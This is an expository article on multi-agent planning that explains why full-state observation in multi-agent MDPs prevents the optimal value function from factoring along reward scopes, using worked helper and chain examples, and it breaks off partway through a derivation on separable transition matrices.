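# Why full-state observation rules out a factored value function in multi-agent planning, and what decentralised policies lose

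## Team decision problems and what "factored" means

Multi-agent planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how several decision-makers, called agents, should act together when the outcomes of their actions are uncertain. The agents may be robots searching a building or contractors repairing a road network. They form a team if they all work for the same reward. A planner ranks their possible courses of action by value, the total reward the team can expect to collect from a given situation onwards. A value function gives this value for every situation.

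With many agents the list becomes impossibly long, because every combination of the agents' circumstances counts as a separate situation. The obvious remedy is to use a factored value function, which is a sum of small functions that each depend on only a few agents. Scharpff, Roijers and colleagues (2015) argued in *Solving Transition-Independent Multi-agent MDPs with Sparse Interactions* that this works exactly for some teams whose members see only their own surroundings, but can be ruled out in general when every member sees everything. They reasoned that an agent that sees the full situation can better predict what its teammates will do, so its best action, and therefore the value, depends on the circumstances of all of them. How far this holds depends a good deal on the sense of "factored", which has at least four meanings in the literature.

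### One decision-maker

The standard model of a single agent acting under uncertainty is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of finite sets of states and actions, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ (the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$) and a reward function $R(s,a,s')$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that once we know the present state, the past does not help us predict the future. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) point out in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* that this is a property of the model and not of the system it describes. If the last few states matter, a modeller can restore the property by including them in a larger state.

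A state usually consists of several features, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features. Boutilier and his co-authors use the running example of an office robot that fetches coffee, delivers mail and tidies a laboratory. Each state specifies one of five locations, one of five levels of tidiness and the answers to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot is holding coffee. This gives 400 states, and each further yes-or-no question doubles the number.

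A policy $\pi$ tells the agent which action to take in each state, and possibly at each time. Suppose the process runs for $h$ steps and the agent simply adds up its rewards. The value of following $\pi$ from state $s$ at time $t$ is then the expected reward of the next step plus the expected value of wherever that step leads:

$$V^{\pi}(s,t)=\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\big[R(s,a,s')+V^{\pi}(s',t+1)\big],\qquad a=\pi(s,t),$$

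with $V^{\pi}(s,h)=0$, since nothing remains to be earned at the end. The best achievable value satisfies the Bellman equation, which has the same form except that the agent picks the best action at every state instead of the one that $\pi$ prescribes:

$$V^{*}(s,t)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\big[R(s,a,s')+V^{*}(s',t+1)\big],\qquad V^{*}(s,h)=0.$$

One can solve the equation for $V^{*}$ backwards from the last step, and any policy that takes a maximising action everywhere is optimal. For processes that never end, it is common to multiply the value of the next state by a discount factor below 1, which keeps the sum of rewards finite. The two equations differ only in the maximum, which causes most of the difficulty with factoring because maxima, unlike expectations, do not pass through sums. The time argument plays little part in what follows, so we drop it and write $V^{\pi}(s)$ and $V^{*}(s)$.

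### What each member of a team sees

A team has $n$ agents, with a joint state $s=(s_1,\dots,s_n)$ and a joint action $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$. The main models of such a team differ in what each agent can observe when it acts.

In the multi-agent Markov decision process (MMDP), every agent observes the full state at every step. Boutilier proposed it in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* as a general framework for studying how far single-agent methods carry over to teams. An MMDP is an MDP whose actions are joint actions. Its policies are full-state policies, meaning that any agent's action may depend on the states of all the agents. Amato (2024) notes in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that distributing such a policy to the team is trivial, because each agent sees $s$, looks up the joint action for $s$ and carries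 out its own part. The agents do need to hold the same policy. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor, and both passing on the left is as good as both passing on the right. If they plan separately, each could choose a different optimal plan, and their actions would then be incompatible.

In a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, the agents no longer share a view of the state. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define it with states, actions, transitions and rewards, plus a set of possible observations for each agent and a probability for each combination of observations given the joint action and the resulting state. Agent $i$'s local policy maps the history of its own observations to an action. The agent needs the history because its latest observation may leave out something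 that an earlier one revealed. A joint policy is a tuple of local policies, and finding the best one is far harder in the worst case than solving an MMDP.

A Dec-MDP is a Dec-POMDP in which the agents' observations together determine the state, even if no single agent's observation does. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, illustrate this with two robots that try to meet on a grid. Each robot sees its own coordinates but not the other's, and the two pairs of coordinates make up the whole state, so the problem is a Dec-MDP. If the state also includes a terrain feature that neither robot can sense, the problem is a Dec-POMDP but not a Dec-MDP. Goldman and Zilberstein also prove that when the agents influence neither each other's movements nor each other's observations, an agent in a Dec-MDP can ignore its history and act on its own current state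 and the time. A local policy is then a function $\pi_i(s_i,t)$.

When Scharpff and colleagues call the MMDP a "centralised" model, they are referring to what the agents observe during execution, not to who works out the plan. One central computer usually plans for a Dec-POMDP too. Bernstein and colleagues describe their subject as "centralized planning for distributed agents", and Goldman and Zilberstein assume that the agents share everything they know while planning offline and lose contact only when they start to act. Amato observes that the definition of an MMDP does not settle whether a single controller issues the actions or each agent chooses its own, and proposes the names Cent-MMDP and Dec-MMDP for the two cases, while admitting that they are not standard. The value of an optimal plan is the same in both cases, since agents that all see $s$ and hold the same policy will take the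 actions the controller would have issued.

The optimal value depends on the set of policies over which the planner maximises. For a team with fixed transitions and rewards, the centralised optimum is the best expected return over full-state policies, and the decentralised optimum is the best over local policies. The centralised optimum is never smaller, because agents that see the full state can still follow any local policy by ignoring the information it doesn't use.

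### Independent transitions and rewards with scopes

Much of the work on factoring concerns teams whose members cannot get in each other's way physically. A team has transition independence if each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, so that the joint transition probability is a product:

$$T(s,a,s')=\prod_{i=1}^{n}T_i(s_i,a_i,s_i').$$

The two robots on the grid satisfy this condition as long as they can only move. Goldman and Zilberstein break it by letting the robots push obstacles. If both robots push the same obstacle from opposite sides, where each one ends up depends on what the other did. The product restricts the effects of actions but not how the agents choose them. Under a full-state policy, agent 1 may choose its action based on agent 2's state, and the two agents' paths can then become correlated even though neither agent's actions affect the other's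 transitions.

Agents in such a team interact through the reward alone. Scharpff and colleagues write the team's reward as a sum of components,

$$R(s,a,s')=\sum_{e}R_e(s_e,a_e,s_e'),$$

where each $e$ is a set of agents and $s_e$ stands for the states of the agents in $e$. The set $e$ is the scope of the component. (More generally, a function has scope $C$ if its value depends only on the variables in $C$.) Their main example is road maintenance. Each contractor has a list of jobs, any of which may overrun with a known probability, and pays its own costs, which gives components with a single agent in their scope. When two contractors close nearby roads at the same time, the traffic suffers more than the two closures would cause separately, and the team pays a fine. The fine is a component whose scope is that pair.

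Any reward can be written as a sum, since a single term that depends on every agent would qualify. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies teams with transition independence whose members' contributions overlap, such as drones that earn one unit for each distinct object that at least one of them has in view. The paper puts the drones in order and credits each with what it adds to those before it. The reward is then a sum of as many terms as there are drones, but the term for the fifth drone depends on the first five and the term for the last drone depends on the whole team. Any function can be decomposed this way, so a decomposition is useful only if the scopes of its terms stay small.

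Factoring can greatly reduce how many numbers must be stored. Twenty agents with ten states each have $10^{20}$ joint states, so a table with one value for each would fill 800 million terabytes at eight bytes per number. If the agents form a chain and the value is a sum of functions of neighbouring pairs, there are 19 pairs with 100 joint states each, and 1,900 numbers describe the same function exactly. Policies can be factored too. Chen and colleagues give a formula for the number of probabilities needed to store a randomised joint policy. For twenty agents with ten states and five actions each, it gives $50^{20}$, or about $10^{34}$, per time step, compared with 1,000 for a set of local policies. They also note that the best joint policy may not factor into local policies.

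Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2011) warn in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* that small scopes in the reward and simple transitions do not guarantee small scopes in the value, even in trivial cases. Their example of a ring of computers shows one reason. An administrator looks after the ring and earns money for each machine that is running, so each reward component concerns one machine. But a machine is more likely to fail if the previous machine in the ring has failed, so the expected income from machine 5 two steps from now depends on machines 3, 4 and 5, and each further step adds the machine before those. Over a long enough horizon, each machine's income depends on the entire ring. (Guestrin and colleagues therefore approximate the value with small-scope functions, following Koller and Parr (1999), who found in *Computing Factored Value Functions for Policies in Structured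 MDPs* that such value functions are often nearly additive.) Transition independence removes this cause, because failure can no longer spread from one agent to the next. If the value of a transition-independent team still fails to factor, the cause must lie in how the agents choose their actions.

### Four objects called factored

When a paper states that "the value" of a team problem factors, it may be referring to any of the following.

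| Object | Symbol | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Return of a single history | $Z(\theta)$ | the sequence $\theta$ of states and actions that actually occurred |
| Value of a fixed policy | $V^{\pi}(s)$ | the state, with the policy held fixed |
| Optimal value | $V^{*}(s)$ | the state, with the best policy in force |
| Value as a function of the policy | $V(\pi)$ | the joint policy, with the start held fixed |

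The return of a history is the easiest. A history $\theta$ lists the joint states and actions from the first step to the last, and its return is the sum of the rewards along the way. Since each reward is a sum of components, one can collect the terms by component:

$$Z(\theta)=\sum_{e}\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}R_e(s_e^{t},a_e^{t},s_e^{t+1}),$$

where the superscripts count time steps. To compute the contribution of component $e$ we need only know what happened to the agents in $e$. There is no expectation here and no choice, so nothing can go wrong. Scharpff and colleagues call the observation seemingly trivial but important, and they build their planning algorithm on it.

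The value of a fixed policy is the expected return, and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, whether or not the terms are independent of one another. Hence

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[Z(\theta)\mid s,\pi\big]=\sum_{e}V^{\pi}_e(s),$$

where $V^{\pi}_e(s)$ is the expected total of component $e$ when the team starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. This holds for every policy, whatever the transitions are and whatever the agents observe. In the sense of having one term per reward component, then, value always splits. The catch is the argument of $V^{\pi}_e$, which is the full state $s$ and not $s_e$. The component looks only at the agents in $e$, but if their actions respond to what agents elsewhere are doing, its expected total can depend on those other agents as well. Nineteen terms that each require a table of $10^{20}$ entries are worse than the single table we started with.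 A value function deserves the name "factored" only if we can replace each term by a function with a small scope.

The optimal value $V^{*}(s)$ is the value of an optimal policy, so it too splits by component, with the same catch. Scharpff and colleagues deny that separate local value functions, one for each component, can add up to the optimal value, and give the formula $V^{*}(s)\neq\sum_e V^{*}_e(s_e)$. On a weaker reading, $V^{*}_e$ is the best that component $e$ could earn if the team optimised for that component alone. These separate optima generally add up to more than $V^{*}$, since the components may want the same agent to do different things, but this alone does not prevent $V^{*}$ from factoring. If one worker has time for only one of two jobs that each pay 1, the separate optima add up to 2, while the true optimum is 1, which is a constant and so factors trivially. The claim at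 issue is the stronger reading, that no small-scope functions of any kind add up to $V^{*}$, and a conflict between components is not enough to establish it.

The last object has a different kind of argument. Fix the starting state, or a probability distribution over starting states, and let the joint policy vary, so that $V(\pi)$ assigns one number to each joint policy. It is the function that a planner for a Dec-POMDP maximises. Here "factored" means that the contribution of component $e$ depends only on the policies of the agents in $e$. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, combine this requirement with the one on states. In their definition, the value of a joint policy factors if

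$$V_{\pi}(s,\vec{o})=\sum_{e}V_{\pi_e}(s_e,\vec{o}_e),$$

where $\vec{o}$ stands for the agents' observation histories and $\pi_e$ for the policies of the agents in $e$. A team problem with this property has what the field calls locality of interaction: if one agent changes its policy, only the components that contain the agent change in value. A planner can then treat the search for a good joint policy as a constraint-optimisation problem on a graph of overlapping neighbourhoods. Oliehoek and colleagues add that in a Dec-POMDP without special structure the components end up involving every agent, so decentralisation alone does not make a value function factored.

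Scharpff and colleagues contrast the MMDP, where they deny that $V^{*}(s)$ is factored, with certain decentralised models that have known exact factorings. Those factorings, at least as Oliehoek and colleagues define them, apply to the value of given local policies. Both claims can be true, but the two cases differ in more than what the agents observe. The factorings take the policy as fixed, whereas $V^{*}(s)$ is the value after the planner has maximised over the policy separately at every state.

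### A test for additivity

To decide whether a function factors, we need a way to tell when two variables interact in it. Let $f(x,y)$ be a function of two variables that each take the values 0 and 1. It is a sum $g(x)+k(y)$ exactly when

$$f(0,0)+f(1,1)-f(0,1)-f(1,0)=0.$$

If $f=g+k$, the condition holds because each of $g(0)$, $g(1)$, $k(0)$ and $k(1)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. Conversely, let $g(x)=f(x,0)$ and $k(y)=f(0,y)-f(0,0)$. Then $g+k$ equals $f$ at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the condition is equivalent to equality at $(1,1)$.

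The size of the left-hand side measures the interaction. Oliehoek and colleagues mention two Mars rovers on opposite sides of a canyon that each can photograph. Two pictures together allow a three-dimensional reconstruction, so they are worth more than the sum of their separate values. If a single picture is worth 1 and both together are worth 3, the test gives $0+3-1-1=1$, which is the bonus for the reconstruction. No sum of individual functions, one for each rover, can represent that bonus, so we need a component with both rovers in its scope.

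With more than two values per variable, the condition must hold for every pair of values of $x$ and every pair of values of $y$. With more than two agents, we vary the states of two and hold the others fixed. If the test fails for agents $i$ and $k$ at any setting of the rest, then any way of writing the function as a sum must include a term that contains both $i$ and $k$. A proposed factoring can therefore be refuted quickly by finding two agents that share no component and four such joint states for which the sum in the test is not zero.

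### The helper example

The smallest team on which one can try this has three agents and a single step. Agents 1 and 3 need help independently, with probabilities $p$ and $q$. Write $s_1=1$ if agent 1 needs help and $s_1=0$ if not, and likewise $s_3$ for agent 3. Agent 2, the helper, has only one state and must choose one of two actions, "help 1" or "help 3". The other two agents have nothing to decide. The team earns 1 if the agent that receives help needed it, and 0 otherwise.

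The reward has two components. $R_{12}$, with scope $\{1,2\}$, equals 1 if agent 2 helps agent 1 and $s_1=1$. $R_{23}$, with scope $\{2,3\}$, equals 1 if agent 2 helps agent 3 and $s_3=1$. Agents 1 and 3 never appear in the same component, and neither affects the other's state, so if small scopes in the reward were enough to give small scopes in the value, we would expect to see them in this team.

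In the MMDP version of the problem, the helper sees both needs before it chooses. A deterministic policy assigns one of two actions to each of four joint states, so there are 16 such policies. In the Dec-MDP version, each agent sees only its own state. The three observations together still determine the joint state, but the helper's own observation never changes, so it can base its choice only on $p$ and $q$. It has two deterministic policies, always helping agent 1 or always helping agent 3.

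All four objects can be written out in full here. The eight possible histories, one for each joint state and action, each have a return of 0 or 1. $V^{\pi}$ for a given policy is a table of four numbers indexed by $s_1$ and $s_3$, and so is $V^{*}$. $V(\pi)$ is a single number, the average of that policy's table with weights from $p$ and $q$. Because agent 2 has only one state, a function with scope $\{1,2\}$ depends only on $s_1$, and one with scope $\{2,3\}$ depends only on $s_3$. The optimal value therefore factors along the reward's scopes exactly when $V^{*}(s_1,s_3)$ is a function of $s_1$ plus a function of $s_3$, which the four-term test can check.

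## Why seeing the full state breaks the factoring

The workshop paper *Solving Multi-agent MDPs Optimally with Conditional Return Graphs* (Scharpff, Roijers and colleagues, 2015) gives the fullest version of the argument, which it describes as an intuition. An agent that observes the full state can predict its teammates' actions better than one that observes only its own state. Each agent should therefore condition its action on the full state. The value function then also depends on the full state, which rules out a factored value function "in general". The conference paper by Scharpff and colleagues skips the step about actions and says that better prediction "directly implies" a value that depends on the full state. *Solving Transition-Independent Multi-agent MDPs with Sparse Interactions (Extended version)* (Scharpff, Roijers and colleagues, 2015) keeps the step. It deserves attention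 because a team's value can depend on everyone's state even when no agent's action has to.

Laid out by its premises, the argument is this:

1. Every agent sees the states of all the agents.
2. A teammate's state tells an agent what that teammate will do, or what it needs.
3. Because the two share a reward, this information changes the agent's own best action.
4. Therefore the expected total of a reward component depends on the states of agents outside its scope.

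The words "or what it needs" go beyond the original, which mentions only predicting actions. Prediction is a slightly odd way to describe an MMDP, because the agents share a joint policy and an agent that sees $s$ can look up what the others will do. In the helper example, agents 1 and 3 have no decisions to make, so there are no actions to look up. The helper learns from their states where its help has value, and that is enough to break the factoring.

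### The helper example fails the test

The helper sees both needs and goes where it is needed, so the team earns 1 unless nobody needs help:

$$V^*(s_1,s_3)=\max(s_1,s_3).$$

The four-term test gives

$$V^*(0,0)+V^*(1,1)-V^*(0,1)-V^*(1,0)=0+1-1-1=-1.$$

Since the result is not zero, no functions $f$ and $g$ satisfy $V^*(s_1,s_3)=f(s_1)+g(s_3)$. The claim about $V^*$ therefore holds for this team in the stronger of the two senses given earlier. The closest sum has the values ¼, ¾, ¾ and 1¼, and differs from $V^*$ by ¼ in every joint state.

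We can also watch the dependence leave its scope. Suppose that the helper goes to agent 1 when both need it. Then the expected totals of the two components are

$$V_{12}=s_1,\qquad V_{23}=s_3(1-s_1).$$

The component $R_{23}$ concerns only agents 2 and 3, yet when agent 3 needs help, the expected total of $R_{23}$ drops from 1 to 0 if agent 1 needs help too. If the helper breaks ties in favour of agent 3 instead, the product term $s_1s_3$ moves to the other component. No tie-breaking rule removes this term, because the expected totals of the two components always sum to $s_1+s_3-s_1s_3$.

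Even when the helper sees the full state, eight of its 16 deterministic policies have an additive value. The reward is 0 when neither agent needs help and 1 when both do, whatever the helper chooses, so only the choice when exactly one agent is in need affects a policy's value. The eight additive policies pick the same agent in both of those states, so their value is $s_1$ or $s_3$. The four optimal policies always pick the agent in need. The remaining four always pick the wrong agent and have value $s_1s_3$, which fails the test with $+1$. They break the factoring as badly as the optimal policies do, because they also choose by comparing the two agents' states.

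### The maximum joins the components

In a team with transition independence, every step of the Bellman equation except the maximum leaves a sum intact. Suppose that the value at the next time step is a sum of functions $W_e(s_e')$ along the scopes of the reward. The expected payoff of joint action $a$ in state $s$ is then

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_e \mathbb{E}\big[R_e(s_e,a_e,s_e')+W_e(s_e')\;\big|\;s_e,a_e\big].$$

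Each term depends only on the states and actions of the agents in $e$, since those agents move independently of the rest. So $Q$ factors in the same way as the reward. But the planner must compute $\max_a Q(s,a)$, and an agent that belongs to two components takes the same action in both. Maximising over that action merges the two components into a single function of all the states in either. The calculation for the previous time step then starts from these larger scopes.

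If no agent belongs to two components, nothing merges. *Reachability-Certified Subteam Decomposition for Locally Interacting Multi-Agent MDPs* (2026) contains a short proof for a team divided into subteams $C$ with no reward that crosses between them. Let $V_C^*$ be the optimal value of subteam $C$ on its own, and put the sum of these functions into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for the whole team. With $r_C$ for the subteam's reward and $\gamma$ for the discount factor,

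$$\max_{a}\sum_C\big[r_C(s_C,a_C)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V_C^*(s_C')\big]=\sum_C\max_{a_C}\big[r_C(s_C,a_C)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V_C^*(s_C')\big]=\sum_C V_C^*(s_C).$$

Substituting the sum of the subteam values into the Bellman equation gives the same sum back. A discounted Bellman equation has only one solution, so this sum is the optimal value. The value therefore factors even though every agent may observe every other agent. The paper notes that exchanging the maximum and the sum in this derivation is valid only if each subteam's available actions do not depend on what the others choose, the transitions are a product across subteams, and no reward depends on more than one subteam.

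In the Dec-MDP version of the helper example, the planner also maximises, but only once, before anyone's state is known. It commits the helper to one agent and earns $\max(p,q)$ on average. That average is not a function of $p$ plus a function of $q$, but the chosen policy's value function does factor over the states, because it is either $s_1$ or $s_3$. With full observation, the planner chooses again in every joint state, so the optimal value function is $\max(s_1,s_3)$, which cannot be written as a function of $s_1$ plus a function of $s_3$.

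For one shared agent with two actions and a single step, we can say exactly when the kink does damage. Call the actions A and B. The advantage of B over A has the form $D(s_1,s_3)=u(s_1)+v(s_3)$, because the payoff of each action is a sum, and

$$V^*=Q_A+\max(0,D).$$

Because $Q_A$ is a sum, $V^*$ is a sum exactly when $\max(0,D)$ is. The function $\max(0,x)$ is straight except for a bend at zero. If $D$ depends on both states and takes both signs, we can apply the four-term test to the smallest and largest values of $u$ and $v$. The four values of $D$ lie on both sides of the bend, and the test does not give zero. Hence $V^*$ factors only if one action is optimal in every joint state or at least one of the two neighbours does not affect the comparison between actions. Outside these cases, the intuition of Scharpff and colleagues is correct for this smallest example.

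### A chain of helpers

With more agents, the link between actions and values is looser. In a row of five agents, for example, agents 1, 3 and 5 may each need help. Agent 2 can help agent 1 or agent 3, and agent 4 can help agent 3 or agent 5. The reward has three components. $R_{12}$ is 1 if agent 1 needs help and agent 2 provides it. $R_{45}$ is 1 if agent 5 needs help and agent 4 provides it. $R_{234}$ is 1 if agent 3 needs help and at least one of agents 2 and 4 provides it.

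Two helpers can meet at most two needs. They can also always meet two if there are two, whichever agents have them, so

$$V^*=\min(2,\;s_1+s_3+s_5)=s_1+s_3+s_5-s_1s_3s_5.$$

The product at the end is an interaction between three agents. If $s_3=1$, the four-term test on agents 1 and 5 gives $1+2-2-2=-1$, although these agents sit at opposite ends of the chain and share no component. If $s_3=0$, it gives $0+2-1-1=0$. Terms that each depend on two agents cannot represent this interaction either. This follows from summing $V^*$ over the eight joint states, with a plus sign when the number of needs is odd and a minus sign when it is even. Any function of only two of the three states contributes zero to this sum, because changing the third state reverses the sign but leaves the function's value the same. For $V^*$ the sum is $3\cdot1-3\cdot2+2-0=-1$, so any exact decomposition must include a term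 that depends on all three states.

Neither helper needs to know all three states, though. Let agent 2 help agent 1 if $s_1=1$ and agent 3 otherwise, and let agent 4 help agent 5 if $s_5=1$ and agent 3 otherwise. This policy is optimal in all eight joint states. Agent 2 looks only at $s_1$ and agent 4 only at $s_5$, and neither ever checks whether agent 3 needs anything. The expected totals of the components are

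$$V_{12}=s_1,\qquad V_{45}=s_5,\qquad V_{234}=s_3\,(1-s_1s_5).$$

Agent 3 goes without help only if both of its potential helpers are busy, and whether they are busy depends on agents 1 and 5. So the claim that each agent's action should depend on the full state is false for this team, but the conclusion drawn from it is still true. The argument only requires that some agent in a component responds to a state outside that component.

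The stronger claim holds again if we add two more agents: agent 7, who may need help, and agent 6, who can help agent 5 or agent 7. Suppose that agents 3 and 5 both need help. If agent 7 also needs help and agent 1 does not, the only way to meet all three needs is for agent 2 to help agent 3, agent 4 to help agent 5 and agent 6 to help agent 7. If agent 1 needs help and agent 7 does not, the only solution is for agent 2 to help agent 1, agent 4 to help agent 3 and agent 6 to help agent 5. Agent 4 must act differently in the two cases, even though both of its neighbours need help in each. It therefore has to know the state of agent 1 or agent 7, but it shares no component with either.

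The pattern continues. If $k$ agents who may need help alternate with $k-1$ helpers, then

$$V^*=\sum_i s_i-\prod_i s_i,$$

where $i$ runs over the agents who may need help. If all $k$ need it, one has to go without. If one of them does not, the helpers to the left of that agent can each turn left and the helpers to the right can each turn right, and everyone else then has a helper of their own. No component of the reward contains more than three agents, however long the chain is, but an exact decomposition of $V^*$ needs a term that depends on all $k$ states. This turns the intuition into a proof for teams with transition independence: a limit on the scopes in the reward gives no limit on the scopes in the optimal value. (The formula for $V^*$ is still very short. A function can fail to factor and have a compact description of some other kind.)

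### Changes that restore the factoring

We can test the premises by changing the helper example one feature at a time and recomputing the value, while every agent still observes the full state.

| Version of the example | $V^*(s_1,s_3)$ | Four-term test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $\max(s_1,s_3)$ | $-1$ |
| A separate helper for each agent | $s_1+s_3$ | $0$ |
| Separate helpers, but only one may go out | $\max(s_1,s_3)$ | $-1$ |
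| Bonus $w$ for choosing "help 1", with $0\le w<1$ | $\max(s_1+w,\,s_3)$ | $w-1$ |
| Same bonus, with $w\ge 1$ | $s_1+w$ | $0$ |
| Helping agent 3 no longer pays | $s_1$ | $0$ |

When each agent has a separate helper, no reward connects the two halves of the team. Each helper can see the other half but has no use for that information. If the helpers then have to share a single vehicle, the reward is unchanged, but the planner can no longer choose their actions separately and the original value returns. Agents can therefore become tied to each other through a shared limit on their actions as well as through a shared reward. Scharpff and colleagues mention one such limit, on global resources, as a further type of interaction, but leave open whether the independence they exploit still holds under it.

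The bonus gives the helper a reason to prefer agent 1 whatever the state. As $w$ grows, the interaction shrinks in proportion, and at $w=1$ it vanishes because helping agent 1 is then the best action in every state. An agent with a dominant action does not need to know its teammates' states to choose optimally. More generally, if some policy is optimal from every joint state and has each agent act only on its own state, then $V^*$ factors along the scopes of the reward, because transition independence makes the agents in each component a separate small process. In the five-agent chain, each helper acts on a neighbour's state, which is enough to break the factoring.

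Factoring can hold in one part of the state space and fail in another. The agents in the last row of the table have stopped interacting, and something similar can happen partway through a longer problem. For example, two contractors who have finished all their jobs on nearby roads cannot cause each other any further fines. Scharpff and colleagues call this conditional reward independence, and their planning algorithm exploits it. From such a state onwards, the value is a sum over the groups that no longer interact, even if it was not a sum before. The five-agent chain has the same property within a single step, since its value is $s_1+s_5$ where $s_3=0$.

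If agents are far from interacting, their dependence on the full state may be too weak to matter. *Locally Interdependent Multi-Agent MDP* (2024) considers agents that affect each other's rewards only when close together and that see only up to a fixed distance. In one of its policies, each group of agents that can see one another acts as if no other agents existed. The guarantee for this policy improves exponentially as visibility grows beyond the distance at which agents interact. An exactly optimal plan may well require an agent to account for another on the far side of the map, but the agent gains very little by doing so if their first meeting is many discounted steps away.

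Full observability rules out an exactly factored value "in general" in the sense that an MMDP with transition independence and small reward scopes is not guaranteed to have an optimal value with small scopes. The chain of helpers proves this. Some fully observable problems still have a factored value, such as the team with separate helpers, whose value is a sum. The workshop paper's statement that fully observable problems "do not belong to the class" that admits an exactly factored value is therefore right about what the model guarantees, but wrong if read as a claim about each such problem. How often the factoring fails in practice depends on how often shared agents face real choices. The exact condition for two actions suggests that failure is normal wherever there is something to coordinate.

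### Coupling through the dynamics

A value function can also fail to factor because one component's transitions depend on another's state, regardless of what anyone observes or chooses. We can measure this effect in the ring of computers studied by Guestrin and colleagues. In their model, a working machine stays up for another step with probability 0.95 if its predecessor in the ring is working and 0.475 if the predecessor has failed. A failed machine comes back with probability 0.0475 if its predecessor is working and 0.0238 if the predecessor has failed. Suppose each working machine earns 1 per step and the administrator never reboots anything, so the policy is fixed and ignores the state.

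For the expected income from machine 3 one step ahead, the four-term test on machines 2 and 3 gives

$$0.0238+0.95-0.475-0.0475=0.4513.$$

If machine 2 is working at the start, the test on machines 1 and 3 two steps ahead gives $0.4513\times0.475\times0.9025\approx0.19$. The second factor is the effect of machine 1 on the chance that machine 2 stays up, and the third is the effect of machine 3's present state on its next one. Machines 1 and 3 are not neighbours, but their interaction is already about a fifth of a machine's income, even though the calculation involves no maximisation.

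We can call this transition coupling, and the effect in the helper example observation coupling. Transition coupling spreads gradually. *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, with the other agents' policies held fixed, an agent's influence travels at most one link per time step along the graph of who affects whom, so rewards further away don't depend on its policy until enough steps have passed. Observation coupling can connect distant agents in a single step. In the chain of helpers, however long it is, if all the agents between the two ends who may need help do need it, someone has to go without exactly when both ends need help too. Transition independence removes transition coupling but not observation coupling. Restricting the helper to its own state would restore the sum in the helper example but would not change the ring of computers.

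Transition coupling can be much more destructive than anything in the chain of helpers. In *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, Allender, Arora and colleagues construct a family of problems with one decision-maker, in which each state variable depends on only a constant number of others and the reward depends on a single variable. They start from a game in which a verifier with limited computing power flips coins to question an all-powerful prover. The contents of the verifier's memory become the state, the prover's replies become the actions, and the decision-maker receives the reward if the verifier is convinced. Small circuits that chose good replies would yield small circuits for every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and most complexity theorists believe that no such circuits exist. On that assumption, infinitely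 many problems in the family have no compact description of a good policy, even if "good" means only within a polynomial factor of the optimum. A value function that was a sum of small-scope terms would provide such a description, because the decision-maker could use it to compute the best action by looking one step ahead. The optimal value function for these problems therefore cannot be written as a sum of small-scope terms or described compactly in any other way.

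This distinction affects how to read one citation. Scharpff and colleagues cite Koller and Parr (1999) when they state that $V^*$ cannot be written as a sum of local value functions. That paper concerns structured problems with a single decision-maker, and its method approximates the value of a given policy. *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (Koller and Parr, 2000) explains that, as an example in the earlier paper showed, factored transitions and rewards usually do not lead to a structured value function, because the value eventually depends on every variable that directly or indirectly influences a reward. This dependence comes from transition coupling. In a team with transition independence and local policies, only the agents in a component influence its reward, so the same reasoning would predict that the value does factor. The citation therefore supports the general warning that structure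 in a model may not carry over to its value, but it does not support the claim that full observation is the cause. That claim needs examples like the helper and the chain.

The two kinds of coupling interact once the agents follow a policy, because a full-state policy can correlate the paths of agents whose transitions are independent, as when a helper walks towards whichever agent needs it. Whether the value of a fixed policy splits between agents therefore depends on the process that the policy creates. *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement* (Chen and Peng, 2025) gives a condition on that process's transition matrix that is necessary and sufficient for the split to hold for all individual rewards.

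## Exactly when a fixed joint policy's value splits between agents

Chen and Peng assume that the team already has a joint policy, possibly one that uses the full state, and that the planner only wants to know its value. Each agent earns its own reward, which depends only on its own state and action. This setting is narrower than that of Scharpff and colleagues, but simple enough to turn their informal argument about prediction into a theorem. For two agents, the value splits into one function per agent for every choice of individual rewards exactly when, under the policy, each agent's state transitions do not depend on the other agent.

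Call the agents A and B and their rewards $r_A(s_A,a_A)$ and $r_B(s_B,a_B)$. Chen and Peng work with the Q-value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, the expected discounted return if the team takes joint action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. They ask when

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=Q_A(s_A,a_A)+Q_B(s_B,a_B).$$

Once the policy is fixed, the team is a Markov chain that hops from one state–action pair to the next. Its transition matrix $P$ has a row for each current pair $(s,a)$ and a column for each next pair $(s',a')$. The entry is the probability that $s'$ follows, times the probability that the policy then picks $a'$. If A and B moved independently, $P$ would be a product $P_A\otimes P_B$, in which each entry is an entry of $P_A$ times an entry of $P_B$. The joint matrix is separable if it is a combination of such products,

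$$P=\sum_j x_j\,P_A^{(j)}\otimes P_B^{(j)},\qquad \sum_j x_j=1,$$

where each $P_A^{(j)}$ and $P_B^{(j)}$ is an ordinary transition matrix for one agent. Otherwise it is entangled. The word comes from quantum physics, where two particles are entangled if their joint state is not a mixture of products. The physicists' mixtures have non-negative weights, whereas the $x_j$ here may be negative, and this turns out to matter.

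### From separable transitions to a sum

The proof that separability is sufficient takes only a few lines of linear algebra. Let $e$ be a vector of ones. The team's reward is then $r_A\otimes e+e\otimes r_B$, and its Q-value is the sum over all future steps:

$$Q^{\pi}=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^tP^t\,(r_A\otimes e+e\otimes r_B).$$

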